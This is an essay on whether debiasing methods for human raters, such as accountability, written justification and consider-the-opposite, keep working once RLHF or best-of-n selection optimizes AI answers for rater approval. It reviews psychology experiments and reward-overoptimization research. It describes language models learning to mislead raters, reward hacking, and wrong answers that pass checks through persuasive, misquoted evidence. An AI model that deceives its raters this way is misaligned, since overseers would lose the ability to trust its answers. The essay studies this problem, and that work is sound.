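# Do methods for debiasing raters still work when AI answers are optimized to win their approval?

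## How raters shape a model, and what debiasing them is meant to do

Companies train AI assistants partly on the judgement of raters, people who read a language model's answers and say which ones are good. The company then adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones the raters approved. Raters make fairly predictable mistakes. For example, they tend to approve of long, confident answers more than the content justifies. Psychologists have spent decades testing methods for making people judge more carefully, such as telling them that they may have to explain a judgement afterwards, and these methods seem an obvious thing to try on raters.

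But nearly all of the psychologists' tests used items that were written before the study and did not change in response to participants' judgments. Training changes a model's answers until raters approve of them, so a method that helps people avoid being misled by today's answers may or may not help with the answers that the next round of training produces.

A rater might have three minutes to decide whether an AI model has correctly answered a question about a story of about 5,000 words. The question is why the captain turned the ship back, and the options are A (the crew threatened mutiny) and B (he realised that the distress signal was a fake). The model has picked B, and its answer comes with a paragraph arguing for B, with two quotations from the story. Reading the whole story at 250 words a minute would take the rater twenty minutes, so she skims, searches for the word "signal", perhaps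 checks that the quotations are real, and otherwise goes by how convincing the paragraph sounds.

The captain is invented, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters nearly the same task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text, so somewhat fewer words). Three minutes is not unusually short for this kind of work, either. They point out that much crowdsourced feedback comes from anonymous, untrained users who may spend about a minute on a judgement.

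### From ratings to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on such verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic description of the method, which was used to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. The researchers started with a model that had already learned to imitate answers written by people, then followed three steps.

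1. People rate. Raters see several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. (The verdict "right" or "wrong" on a single answer, as in the story case, can play the same part.)
2. A reward model learns the ratings. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, its prediction of how much raters would like that answer.
3. The developer trains the language model to score highly. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

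In the second step, the developer trains a reward model, which gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual rule takes the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ to be σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a large lead gives nearly one. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices that raters made. The rule doesn't include whether an answer is true. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, stresses that the chosen answer in such data is often not correct. Raters only preferred it to the alternatives shown with it, and all of the answers may be wrong.

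In the third step, most developers use r(x, y) − λ·KL instead of the raw score, where KL measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and λ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Developers add the penalty because the score only approximates what people want, and a model pushed hard enough towards high scores will produce bad answers that score well. The penalty limits this over-optimization but doesn't eliminate it. Lambert calls over-optimization unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model.

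Developers usually go through these steps more than once. Ouyang and colleagues noted that all three can be repeated. Raters compare answers from the current best model, and developers train a new reward model on those comparisons, then use it to train a new language model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a continuing process of updating both the preference data and the reward models. So if a company changes how its raters work in order to debias them, the next routine round of training optimizes the model against the new way of working.

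Developers no longer refine models with RLHF alone. For mathematics and code, they also use tasks where a program can check the answer, and AI models now supply some of the ratings that people once gave. Lambert says the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest models is unknown. People still do some of the rating. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve the company's models.

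### Correctness, human rating and training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. In the story case, correctness is whether the story really supports B, the human rating is what the rater concludes after three minutes, and the training reward is the score that the reward model gives to the answer. Establishing correctness can take several careful readers with no time limit, while a rating takes one hurried reader. The reward model computes a reward in a fraction of a second, which is why training uses rewards.

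Each time a developer replaces one measure of quality with a cheaper one, a gap opens between the two. If the reward model gave high scores to answers that repeat the question four times, training would produce such answers. But any rater who saw one would reject it, and the developer would notice and fix the fault. A gap between the reward and the rating is therefore a nuisance that people can catch.

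The gap between the rating and correctness is worse. Training rewards a wrong answer that raters accept as much as a right one. Suppose raters accept B because the paragraph for B reads well, although the story supports A. The reward model learns from their verdicts to score similar paragraphs highly, so training produces more of them and approval rises. A developer who spot-checks a few answers is also short of time, sees the same persuasive paragraphs, and may well conclude that the model has improved. Wen and colleagues make this point about developers and include themselves among those who could miss the problem.

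A surface cue is a feature of an answer that raises its rating without making it more likely to be correct. *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models, lists several: length, unnecessary detail, formatting, emojis, assertive language that does not reflect correctness, and agreement with the user (sycophancy). In the story case, a cue might be the paragraph's confident tone, or a genuine quotation that has no bearing on why the captain turned back. Reward models pick up preferences for these cues from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looks in the training data for the origin of reward models' preference for length, structure and jargon. Lambert thinks developers can detect and reduce a preference for wordiness fairly easily, whereas sycophancy reflects human weaknesses that a company's instructions to raters usually don't cover.

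The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. It measures the damage from optimizing for approval better than the overall approval rate does, because the approval rate rises whether a model becomes more persuasive or more accurate.

### What the protocols ask of a rater

In research on judgement, a bias is an undue influence of irrelevant information, and debiasing means reducing that influence. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) reviews debiasing methods in these terms. The influence of a surface cue on a rating fits this definition of bias closely. Three of the methods could fit easily into a rating interface, and "debiasing protocol" below means any one of these three or a combination of them.

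Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain one's judgement to someone else. In the story case, a notice tells the rater before she starts that a supervisor may call at the end of the shift and ask her to defend any of her verdicts. Axt and To suggest that this works by making people more critical of their own thinking. It should matter that she does not know what the supervisor thinks of the answer, because if she knew the supervisor favoured B, she could simply say B. According to *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers*, people become more likely to weigh alternatives and process the relevant information systematically when they expect to answer to an audience whose preferences they do not fully know.

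A justification requirement makes the rater give reasons for each rating. Here the rater must type a sentence or two saying which lines of the story support her verdict before she can submit it. Psychologists often treat giving reasons as one way of imposing accountability, as *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* does, but either can occur without the other. A rater may expect a call about her ratings that never comes, and so never give reasons, or she may type reasons every three minutes and suspect that nobody reads them.

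Consider-the-opposite is an instruction to look for reasons why one's first judgement could be wrong. It goes back to *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which traced several biases to a failure to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. A rater about to accept answer B would have to write down a reason why answer A might be right before confirming. In a more elaborate recent version, from *AI assessment changes human behavior*, people imagine themselves as a judge or juror and then write down why and how they could be wrong.

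None of the three protocols gives the rater more time. Unless the company also extends the limit, she has to do the typing within her three minutes. But a protocol can redirect her time from the paragraph back to the story.

Debiasing could also just make a rater more suspicious of every answer. A rater who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero but is useless. This is a particular concern for consider-the-opposite, because one mechanism Axt and To list for it is that thinking of alternatives makes people less certain and moves them towards the middle of the scale. If that were its only effect, raters would approve fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Any fall in false positives therefore needs checking against the number of correct answers that raters now reject.

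In the standard pipeline, the reward model is trained only on raters' verdicts. Its training data doesn't include the reasons raters type or their expectation that a supervisor will call. A debiasing protocol can therefore change the model only by changing which answers raters accept.

### Two views of what retraining would do

Suppose a protocol helps raters accept fewer wrong answers from today's model. If the company adopts it, collects new ratings and retrains the model, does the improvement last?

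On what can be called the durability view, debiasing still works when answers are optimized for approval, because the protocol makes deception harder in general. Raters have to find lines in the story that support their verdict, and the model cannot rewrite the story. Fewer wrong answers will survive this comparison with the text, and those that fail earn low rewards, so training favours persuasive writing less and picking the right option more. This doesn't require perfect raters, only that convincing wrong answers become harder for training to reach than correct ones. Another point in the view's favour is that none of the protocols targets a particular cue. They ask raters to think more about the answer as a whole, so they don't obviously leave any single blind spot open.

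The substitution view holds that a protocol only changes which cues earn reward. However a careful rater uses her three minutes, she will approve some wrong answers, and training will favor those answers because they are rewarded. If she has to justify her choice, for example, a wrong answer can supply a genuine line from the story, taken out of context, for her to paste into the form. Training then rewards quotable lines instead of a confident tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes a similar claim about reward models, that correcting one bias redirects optimization pressure to other features correlated with it. Developers usually identify and correct exploited features one at a time, as *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) observes, which leaves room for such shifts. But applying the claim about reward models to raters requires separate evidence, because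 a protocol that changes how a person reads may work differently from a patch for one bias.

Two measurements separate the durability view from the substitution view. The gain on fixed answers is the fall in the false positive rate when raters apply a protocol to answers that were not optimized against it. The gain after retraining is the fall that remains once the model has been optimized against raters who use the protocol. In a hypothetical example, ordinary raters accept 60% of a model's wrong answers and raters using the protocol accept 40% of the same answers, so the gain on fixed answers is 20 points. The company then retrains the model against raters who use the protocol. If those raters accept about 42% of the new model's wrong answers, the gain after retraining is 18 points, which supports the durability view. If they accept 58%, the gain is only 2 points, which supports the substitution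 view. Both views are compatible with the initial 20-point gain, so no experiment on fixed answers can show which is right. The truth may also lie in between, with half the gain surviving or the gain shrinking a little in each round of retraining.

The views also differ on what the new answers would be like. If durability is right, the retrained model should answer more questions correctly, because correctness has become the easier way to win approval. If substitution is right, the share of correct answers should hardly change, while the wrong answers take on new features suited to the protocol, such as the misused quotation.

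Researchers also have to measure correctness, because the false positive rate alone can mislead. If retraining teaches the model to get the easier questions right, the remaining wrong answers will be about harder questions, where almost any rater is easier to fool. The rate could then rise even though the protocol worked. Wen and colleagues remove much of this distortion by comparing the old and new models only on questions that both get wrong.

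## What the laboratory experiments on debiasing tested

How far the experiments on the three protocols apply to raters depends on who chose the items, whether the items were selected because they fooled people like the participants, what the researchers measured, and how large the effect was. In all the experiments, researchers wrote or picked the items, sometimes after a pilot test, and nobody searched for items that would fool a participant who was already using the protocol. The measures vary much more between experiments, and few resemble a false positive rate.

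### Looking for reasons against a first judgement

Lord and colleagues tested consider-the-opposite in two experiments with 150 participants. In one, people read new evidence about a social issue. People with views on an issue tend to accept evidence for their own side and find fault with the rest, which psychologists call biased assimilation. In the other experiment, participants tested an impression of someone's personality, a task in which people tend to look for whatever would confirm the impression. Some participants were explicitly told to consider the opposite, and others got materials that made the opposite possibility hard to miss. A comparison group was asked to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

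Lord and colleagues report that, in both experiments, consider-the-opposite corrected the bias more than the plea for fairness did. A wish to please the experimenter can't easily explain the difference, because the plea makes what the experimenter hopes to see at least as obvious. People who mean to be fair apparently also need a procedure. A rating interface could also copy the version that used the materials to prompt people to consider the opposite, by showing the rater a case for answer A next to the model's case for B, though somebody would have to write the case for A.

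The clearest numbers come from work on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. Anchoring resists most remedies, and in earlier research neither prizes for accuracy nor explicit warnings had reduced it. For *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 German car mechanics and dealers, most of whom had more than ten years in the trade. The experimenter posed as a customer who wondered whether a dent was worth fixing. He told half of the experts that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks, and told the other half 5,000. He then asked whether that price was too high or too low, and what the car was worth. Before half of the experts gave their estimate, he also told them that a friend thought the price was too high (or too low, if he had named the low figure),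 and asked them for arguments against the price.

With the car in front of them, experts who went straight to their estimate valued it at 3,563 marks on average after the high figure and 2,520 after the low one, a gap of 1,043 marks. One extra question asking for counterarguments before the estimate reduced this bias by two thirds. The averages were then 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347 marks.

That result is impressive, but the experimenter knew whether each anchor would raise or lower estimates and asked for arguments in the other direction. A company that adds a question to its rating form doesn't know which of today's answers are wrong. Narrowing the gap between high-anchor and low-anchor estimates also doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. An independent expert thought a dealer would buy the car for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500. After the high anchor, the average estimate was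 within that range for experts who gave no counterarguments and below it for those who gave some.

A second study by Mussweiler and colleagues helps explain this. They asked 31 students how likely it was that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election, and how likely it was that the opposition would nominate Oskar Lafontaine. Each student first compared the probability with an anchor of 20% or 80%. This time the researchers varied whether students listed three arguments for or against the outcome independently of the anchor, so some students argued in the same direction as their anchor. Estimates after a high anchor were 0.65 standard deviations above those after a low one. Students who argued for the outcome gave estimates 0.97 standard deviations above those of students who argued against it. This difference didn't depend detectably on the anchor, though with so few students the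 study could have missed a modest dependence.

Listing arguments pushed the estimate in the direction of the arguments, and it reduced the anchor's influence only when that happened to be the right direction. A form that makes the rater write down why answer A might be right will push her towards A whether the model's answer, B, is right or wrong. Mussweiler and colleagues concede in a note that their procedure may similarly distort an accurate judgement if people correct for an influence that isn't there.

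### Expecting to answer to someone

Much of the early work on accountability came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) summarizes his experiments from 1983 to 1987. Participants who expected to justify their views remembered the evidence in a legal case better and stopped giving extra weight to whatever came first. They were more aware of how circumstances had shaped another person's essay. They also predicted other people's answers to a personality test more accurately, and with more realistic confidence. The personality-test result comes closest to what a company would want from its raters, because those predictions could be right or wrong.

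In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. They led some participants to expect anonymity and others to expect to defend their opinions in a taped conversation with another participant, whose politics they either didn't know or knew to be liberal or conservative. They had half of the participants write down their thoughts before stating a position and half afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, giving higher scores to people who saw several sides of an issue and connected them.

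Among participants who wrote before taking a position, those accountable to someone of unknown views scored 2.05 for complexity, against 1.56 for the anonymous group. Those accountable to a known liberal scored only 1.66, but their opinions moved in a liberal direction, from 4.80 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale. Among participants who had already taken a position, those accountable to someone of unknown views scored lower than the anonymous group (1.39 against 1.64), apparently because they put their effort into defending what they had just said.

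The gain in complexity was not large, at half a point on a seven-point scale, and it does not show that the opinions became more accurate, because there is no correct answer on tuition fees to compare them with. Still, the result on timing matters for requiring raters to justify their verdicts. A rater who clicks "correct" and then types her reasons has already taken a position, so she may only give the best case for her first impression. Asking her to note what the story says about the captain before she gives a verdict would come closer to the condition that worked.

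Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability weakens a bias, strengthens it or makes no difference. They found that accountability helps only when people learn they are accountable before they form an opinion and don't know what the audience thinks. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people also have to respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify something they have already said or done. He thought most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

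A company could probably meet these conditions for a rater's first verdict, but it gets harder after that. A rater who hears back from her supervisor learns what the supervisor likes, and a rater whose pay depends on agreeing with other raters can guess her audience's views. Tetlock's participants also had five minutes just to write down their thoughts on each issue, which is longer than the rater in the story case has for her whole task.

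### Accountable raters in performance appraisal

Participants who play a manager and rate employees are probably the closest match to AI raters in this literature. Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, showed 247 students videotaped scenes of four fictional subordinates. They set each subordinate's true score through the mix of good and bad scenes, so they could check every rating against it. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated more accurately. This is the most direct support for a justification requirement among the experiments described so far, because the participants were rating someone's work and the ratings had a right answer.

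But the researchers also told some students that their subordinates' earlier ratings had been too low. In that group, students who had to justify their ratings gave more favourable ones than students who did not. The requirement seems to have made raters attend more closely to the scenes and to a hint about what somebody wanted. A rater who suspects that the company wants its new model to do well has a similar hint.

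In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. When participants knew that a supervisor had already given the interviewer a poor rating, accountability made their own ratings harsher and less accurate. When they didn't know, accountability did not make their ratings more accurate, although the researchers had predicted it would. Unexpectedly, knowing the supervisor's view did not reduce the care taken by participants who expected both feedback on their justifications and a reward for matching the true scores.

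Professionals seem to be susceptible too. *Do the Right Thing* studied account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and sometimes led them to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable. In a review of research on the subject, Hall (2015) lists flawed performance evaluations and increased age stereotyping among the documented harmful effects of accountability.

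### When careful judges do worse

A wrong answer may contain many true but irrelevant details. Tetlock and Boettger tested how similar details affect people who expect to justify their judgments. In one task, their 160 participants predicted a student's grade average. Some learned only how many hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Others also learned that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, that his friends thought him honest, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Such details make people's predictions less extreme, as if they diluted the relevant fact. This dilution was greater among participants who expected to justify their predictions.

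Accountability made people use more of the information in front of them, but it didn't make them better at telling which of it was useful. Accountable people also responded more strongly to extra facts that did matter, such as whether Robert found his courses boring. If they had only been avoiding extreme predictions because those are hard to defend, they would have responded less to these facts too.

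The researchers screened 50 facts for the grades task and kept as irrelevant only those that at least 80% of pilot participants judged to be of no value. Students could therefore recognize these details as useless when asked directly, yet the details still swayed accountable students. A rater facing a paragraph full of genuine but irrelevant quotations has a similar problem, though she can go back to the story, whereas Robert's judges had nothing else to consult. The selection of facts was also mild compared with what training does to answers, because the researchers looked only for irrelevant facts and did not test thousands of them to find those that misled accountable judges most.

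Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, cite more worrying evidence that accountability can make people more susceptible to bad reasoning that sounds plausible. A persuasive paragraph for the wrong option contains that kind of reasoning. They also describe a dispute over whether analysts should answer for their process or their results. Analysts who must show that they followed a careful process may only make a show of care for their superiors, while those who answer for results can inflate their scores by taking on easy questions. Raters could do the same if they were able to paste stock phrases into the reasons box or skip hard items. The psychologist Janina Hoffmann suggests that accountability for the process may help only when people have to weigh and integrate all the information they have. Finding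 the one line that settles why the captain turned back is a different kind of task.

Another weakness of consider-the-opposite is that it depends on how easily the opposing reasons come to mind. Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues (2007), in *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight*, describe a study of students facing their first psychology exam. The students listed either three thoughts, which was easy, or twelve, which was hard, about succeeding or about failing, then estimated their chances. Among students who listed three, those who wrote about failure had lower expectations than those who wrote about success. Among students who listed twelve, the pattern reversed. Students who struggled to find reasons for failing seem to have taken that difficulty as evidence that failure wasn't very likely.

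To answer the objection that long lists persuade less because the twelfth reason on anyone's list will be poor, Schwarz and colleagues had some people only read lists that others had written. These readers, who had not struggled to produce reasons themselves, found the long lists more persuasive than the short ones.

In the story case, a rater who tries to think of a reason for A and can't will probably trust B more than she did before. The protocol therefore helps her if the paragraph for B leaves an obvious gap, because she will find an objection quickly, but if the paragraph already covers the obvious objections, she will struggle and may take the struggle as confirmation of B. Asking for one reason is presumably safer than asking for several, but even one may be hard to find in the time she has.

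Judges can also overcorrect. Tetlock, Mitchell and Murray (2008), in *The Challenge of Debiasing Personnel Decisions*, argue that measures against a bias will overcorrect if the bias is smaller than reformers assume. In the paper's hypothetical debate, sceptics expect accountability to turn a slight bias against black candidates into a slight bias in their favour. Someone rating AI answers who overcorrected would start to reject correct answers for being long or confident. The sceptics also doubt that laboratory findings on stereotypes carry over to workplaces, because managers know far more about the people they judge than laboratory participants do and have more reason to judge them well. This point could count for or against the protocols. Paid raters may be less biased than students to begin with, in which case a protocol would have less bias to correct and be more likely to do harm.

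### Do the effects last and carry over?

A company could train its raters once instead of building a protocol into the form, but the effect would then have to last for weeks and carry over to material that the training didn't cover. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for studies that had tested either. From 52 articles they kept 12, all of which measured bias again at least two weeks after the training. Only one of the 12 also tested transfer. They counted transfer only if people behaved differently in a realistic setting outside the training, without knowing that anyone was measuring their bias. A fresh set of similar test questions didn't count.

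Eleven of the 12 studies used training games or videos. Most found that the games still reduced bias at the follow-up, often eight weeks later, and the one study that tested transfer found signs of it. Korteling and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is too little evidence to expect such training to help people much in real decisions. The studies were few and overlapped heavily in the biases and kinds of training they covered.

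A 2019 field experiment by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge had more encouraging results. They trained graduate students to resist confirmation bias, some before and some after the students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody told the students that the case was connected to the training. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their initial hypothesis.

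When the rating form requires a protocol for every item, forgetting it is less of a concern than the risk that raters will fill in the box out of habit, without thinking. Transfer, which in this literature means applying what one has learned to a new problem, matters more. The business case was new to the students, but its text was finished before the training began and would not have changed even if every student had avoided the bias it tested for.

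### What an average over test items estimates

Most of these experiments used very few items. Mussweiler and colleagues used one car in their first study and two political questions in their second. Tetlock and Boettger used two fictional people, Mero and Motowidlo used four, and the study of audiences and timing covered four policy issues. In 1999 the psychologists Gary Wells and Paul Windschitl warned that a result from so few items may reflect peculiarities of those items, and urged researchers to sample items as they sample participants.

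The bias that a protocol should correct can change with the materials. In *Law and order effects*, 407 law students judged a murder case after reading incriminating and exonerating evidence in various orders. The researchers predicted that early evidence would count most, but late evidence did. In Tetlock's legal experiment, accountability had stopped people from giving too much weight to early evidence. The murder case produced no such bias to correct, and a protocol that drew attention to later evidence might have increased the bias toward it.

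In 2012 Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny set out the statistics of the problem, which can be applied to raters as follows. Let dⱼ be the fall in the share of raters who accept wrong answer j when they use the protocol. A study with m wrong answers estimates the average of dⱼ over the population those answers came from. If dⱼ varies from answer to answer with standard deviation τ, the choice of answers alone gives the estimate a standard error of τ/√m. If τ is 20 percentage points, that error is about 14 points for two answers and 2 points for a hundred. Recruiting more raters doesn't reduce it. A study with thousands of raters and two answers can therefore measure the protocol's effect on those two answers very precisely and still give a poor estimate of its effect on another answer.

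The remedy is to use many items and treat them as a sample in the analysis. This works if new items come from the same population as those in the study. A retrained model's answers come from a different population, because training has favoured whatever raters approved.

Suppose a protocol lowers acceptance by 40 points on half of a model's wrong answers and has no effect on the other half. A study with enough items will correctly find an average gain of 20 points. If the company then trains the model to win approval from raters who use the protocol, the wrong answers it still gives will come mostly from the half the protocol doesn't affect, and the gain could fall towards zero even though the study was right. The gain would last if the protocol lowered acceptance by 20 points on every wrong answer the model could write, because there would be no unaffected wrong answers for training to favor.

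A study that reported only the average effect would not show a difference between the two protocols. Distinguishing them requires an estimate of how much the effect varies between items, including any items on which it is negative, as accountability's effect was when Robert's description mentioned tennis. One car or two fictional people are too few to estimate that variation. A larger sample of today's answers would be enough, but only for the kinds of answer the model already writes.

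## How optimization finds the wrong answers a rater accepts

A developer can optimize answers for a rater without training anything. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to the same question, and the developer scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. In the story example, the model might write 16 paragraphs about why the captain turned back. A few sound unsure, and one quotes a line that plainly supports A. These score too low to be kept, and the rater sees only the paragraph with the highest score.

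In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare choosing the highest-scoring answer to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, and the highest-scoring answer often has a score that is too high. Choosing from more candidates makes this worse, because an overrated answer is more likely to be among them.

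### When every candidate is wrong

Suppose a question is too hard for the model, so every answer it writes is wrong. An unaided rater accepts 40% of these answers, and a rater using a debiasing protocol accepts 10%. On a fixed set of answers, the protocol therefore reduces acceptance of wrong answers by 30 percentage points.

If a rater accepts a share q of wrong answers, she rejects all n wrong candidates with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. She therefore accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, and when she does, the selector keeps one she accepted.

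| Candidates (n) | Unaided rater accepts | Debiased rater accepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| 4 | 87% | 34% | 53 points |
| 16 | 99.97% | 81.5% | about 18 points |
| 64 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | about 0.1 points |

The protocol's benefit grows and then shrinks as answers are selected from more candidates. A company that tested the protocol on lightly selected answers would see a larger benefit than on unselected ones, and might conclude that it withstands optimization. At 64 candidates the benefit has almost disappeared, although neither rater has become less careful.

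With the debiased rater, the selector needs about 4.8 times as many candidates to reach the same pass rate (ln 0.6 / ln 0.9). Keeping the highest-scoring answer is enough to deceive her, even if nobody intends to.

This calculation assumes that the candidates are independent, that the rater always judges the same answer the same way, that the selector has her verdicts in advance, and that the model has no correct answer to find. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice, and some of the differences help the debiased rater a good deal.

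### From selection to training

Reinforcement learning does the same thing gradually, by making answers like the high-scoring ones slightly more likely with each round of training. Suppose each round doubles the odds that a wrong answer is one the rater accepts. These odds start at 2 to 3 for the unaided rater and 1 to 9 for the debiased rater. After five rounds, the unaided rater accepts 96% of the wrong answers and the debiased rater accepts 78%. After ten rounds, they accept 99.9% and 99.1%.

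Training updates the model as it goes, whereas best-of-n uses the same model for every question. If a quotation taken out of context wins approval on one story, training makes the model more likely to use one on the next. As these changes accumulate, the model can come to write answers that the original model would almost never have written.

The KL penalty limits how far optimization can push the model toward wrong answers that a rater accepts. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that the penalty keeps the model's answers similar to those the reward model learned from, where the reward model's scores should be most reliable.

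If accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0, training with the penalty ideally multiplies the odds of an acceptable answer by e^(1/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1, the odds rise less than threefold, and the two raters accept 64% and 23% of wrong answers. With λ = 0.2, the odds rise 148-fold, a little over seven doublings, and the raters accept 99% and 94%. Khalaf and colleagues show that a version of best-of-n with a randomly chosen n comes very close to this kind of ideal result, at least when rewards are spread evenly over their range. The arithmetic of selection is therefore a reasonable guide to the ideal result of penalized training.

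A strong penalty preserves the protocol's benefit by keeping the model close to how it started, but this also limits how much the model can improve.

The penalty also depends on how unlikely an answer was originally, not on whether it misleads anyone. Suppose training eliminates every wrong answer that the debiased rater would reject and leaves the others in their old proportions. Each remaining answer becomes ten times as likely, so the KL is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For the unaided rater, the same change gives a KL of 0.9 nats. Moving entirely to an answer that the original model wrote once in a million attempts would give 13.8. The penalty is much better at preventing bizarre text, such as an answer that repeats the question four times, than at preventing a fluent paragraph with a misleading quotation, because the original model already writes many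 such paragraphs.

### When correct answers compete

The example looks so bad for the protocol mainly because the model has no correct answer to offer. Suppose instead that 20% of its candidates are correct, that both raters accept 90% of correct answers, and that the selector picks at random from the answers a rater would accept. Then 64% of the selected answers are wrong with the unaided rater, compared with 31% with the debiased rater.

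Once the rater would accept at least one candidate, raising n doesn't change these figures, because the additional candidates include correct and incorrect answers in the same proportions. This is the best protection a debiased rater has, and it fits the durability view. This protection weakens as questions get harder. If only 2% of candidates are correct, 96% of the selected answers are wrong with the unaided rater and 84% with the debiased one. It also weakens if the protocol makes the rater too suspicious. If she accepted only half of the correct answers in the first case, wrong answers would rise from 31% to 44% of those selected.

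With enough candidates, the rater accepts every selected answer, so her false positive rate (the share of wrong answers she accepts) is 100% with or without the protocol. A researcher who measured only that rate would conclude that the protocol had failed, even though it halved the number of wrong answers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this kind of competition in programming. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in a standard benchmark and kept those that passed its unit tests, which are short automatic checks. They then ran a much larger set of tests to see which of these programs worked. Among the programs that passed the unit tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited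 attempts, because too many of their passing programs were faulty.

When Stroebl and colleagues included a penalty for faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Tasks that still have no passing program after many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. Unit tests don't respond to a confident tone, so these numbers can't be applied to raters. But an answer that raters accept should also be more likely to be wrong when the question is hard, which suggests that a protocol will help raters least on hard questions, where they most need it.

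This competition is also milder with accept-or-reject verdicts than with graded scores. When the selector keeps the highest score, rare answers with extreme scores matter most. Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as true quality plus an error. They prove that if very large errors are rare enough ("light-tailed") and errors are independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, some models can get an enormous reward while staying close to the original model and being no better than it.

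They examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. Their favorable result also requires quality to have no upper limit, but an answer about why the captain turned back can't be better than correct. Once the model reliably chooses A, any further increase in reward has to come from something else.

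### Reward models copy raters imperfectly

In training, the selector is usually the reward model, which sometimes mispredicts raters' verdicts. For the earlier question on which every candidate is wrong, suppose the reward model gives a high score to 80% of the answers a rater would accept and 20% of those she would reject. If the selector picks at random among the high-scoring answers, the debiased rater accepts 31% of its choices and the unaided rater 73%, however many candidates there are. The protocol still helps because the reward model doesn't predict exactly which answers the rater will accept.

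Companies have good reasons to make reward models more accurate, though, and this reduces the protection because a model that predicts approval better also predicts mistaken approval better. If the reward model gives a high score to only 2% of the answers that a rater would reject, the two raters accept 82% and 96%.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of this imperfection. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

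The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on up to 1,000 candidates and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

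Later work has extended these results more than it has overturned them:

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not cure it and may have made it worse.
- *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) showed that the usual formula for the KL of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, can be far from the true value. In the example with the debiased rater, the formula keeps growing with n, but the true KL never exceeds 2.3 nats.
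- Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as best-of-n selection gets stronger. It may also rise throughout or fall from the start, so a decline after an initial improvement is common but not universal.

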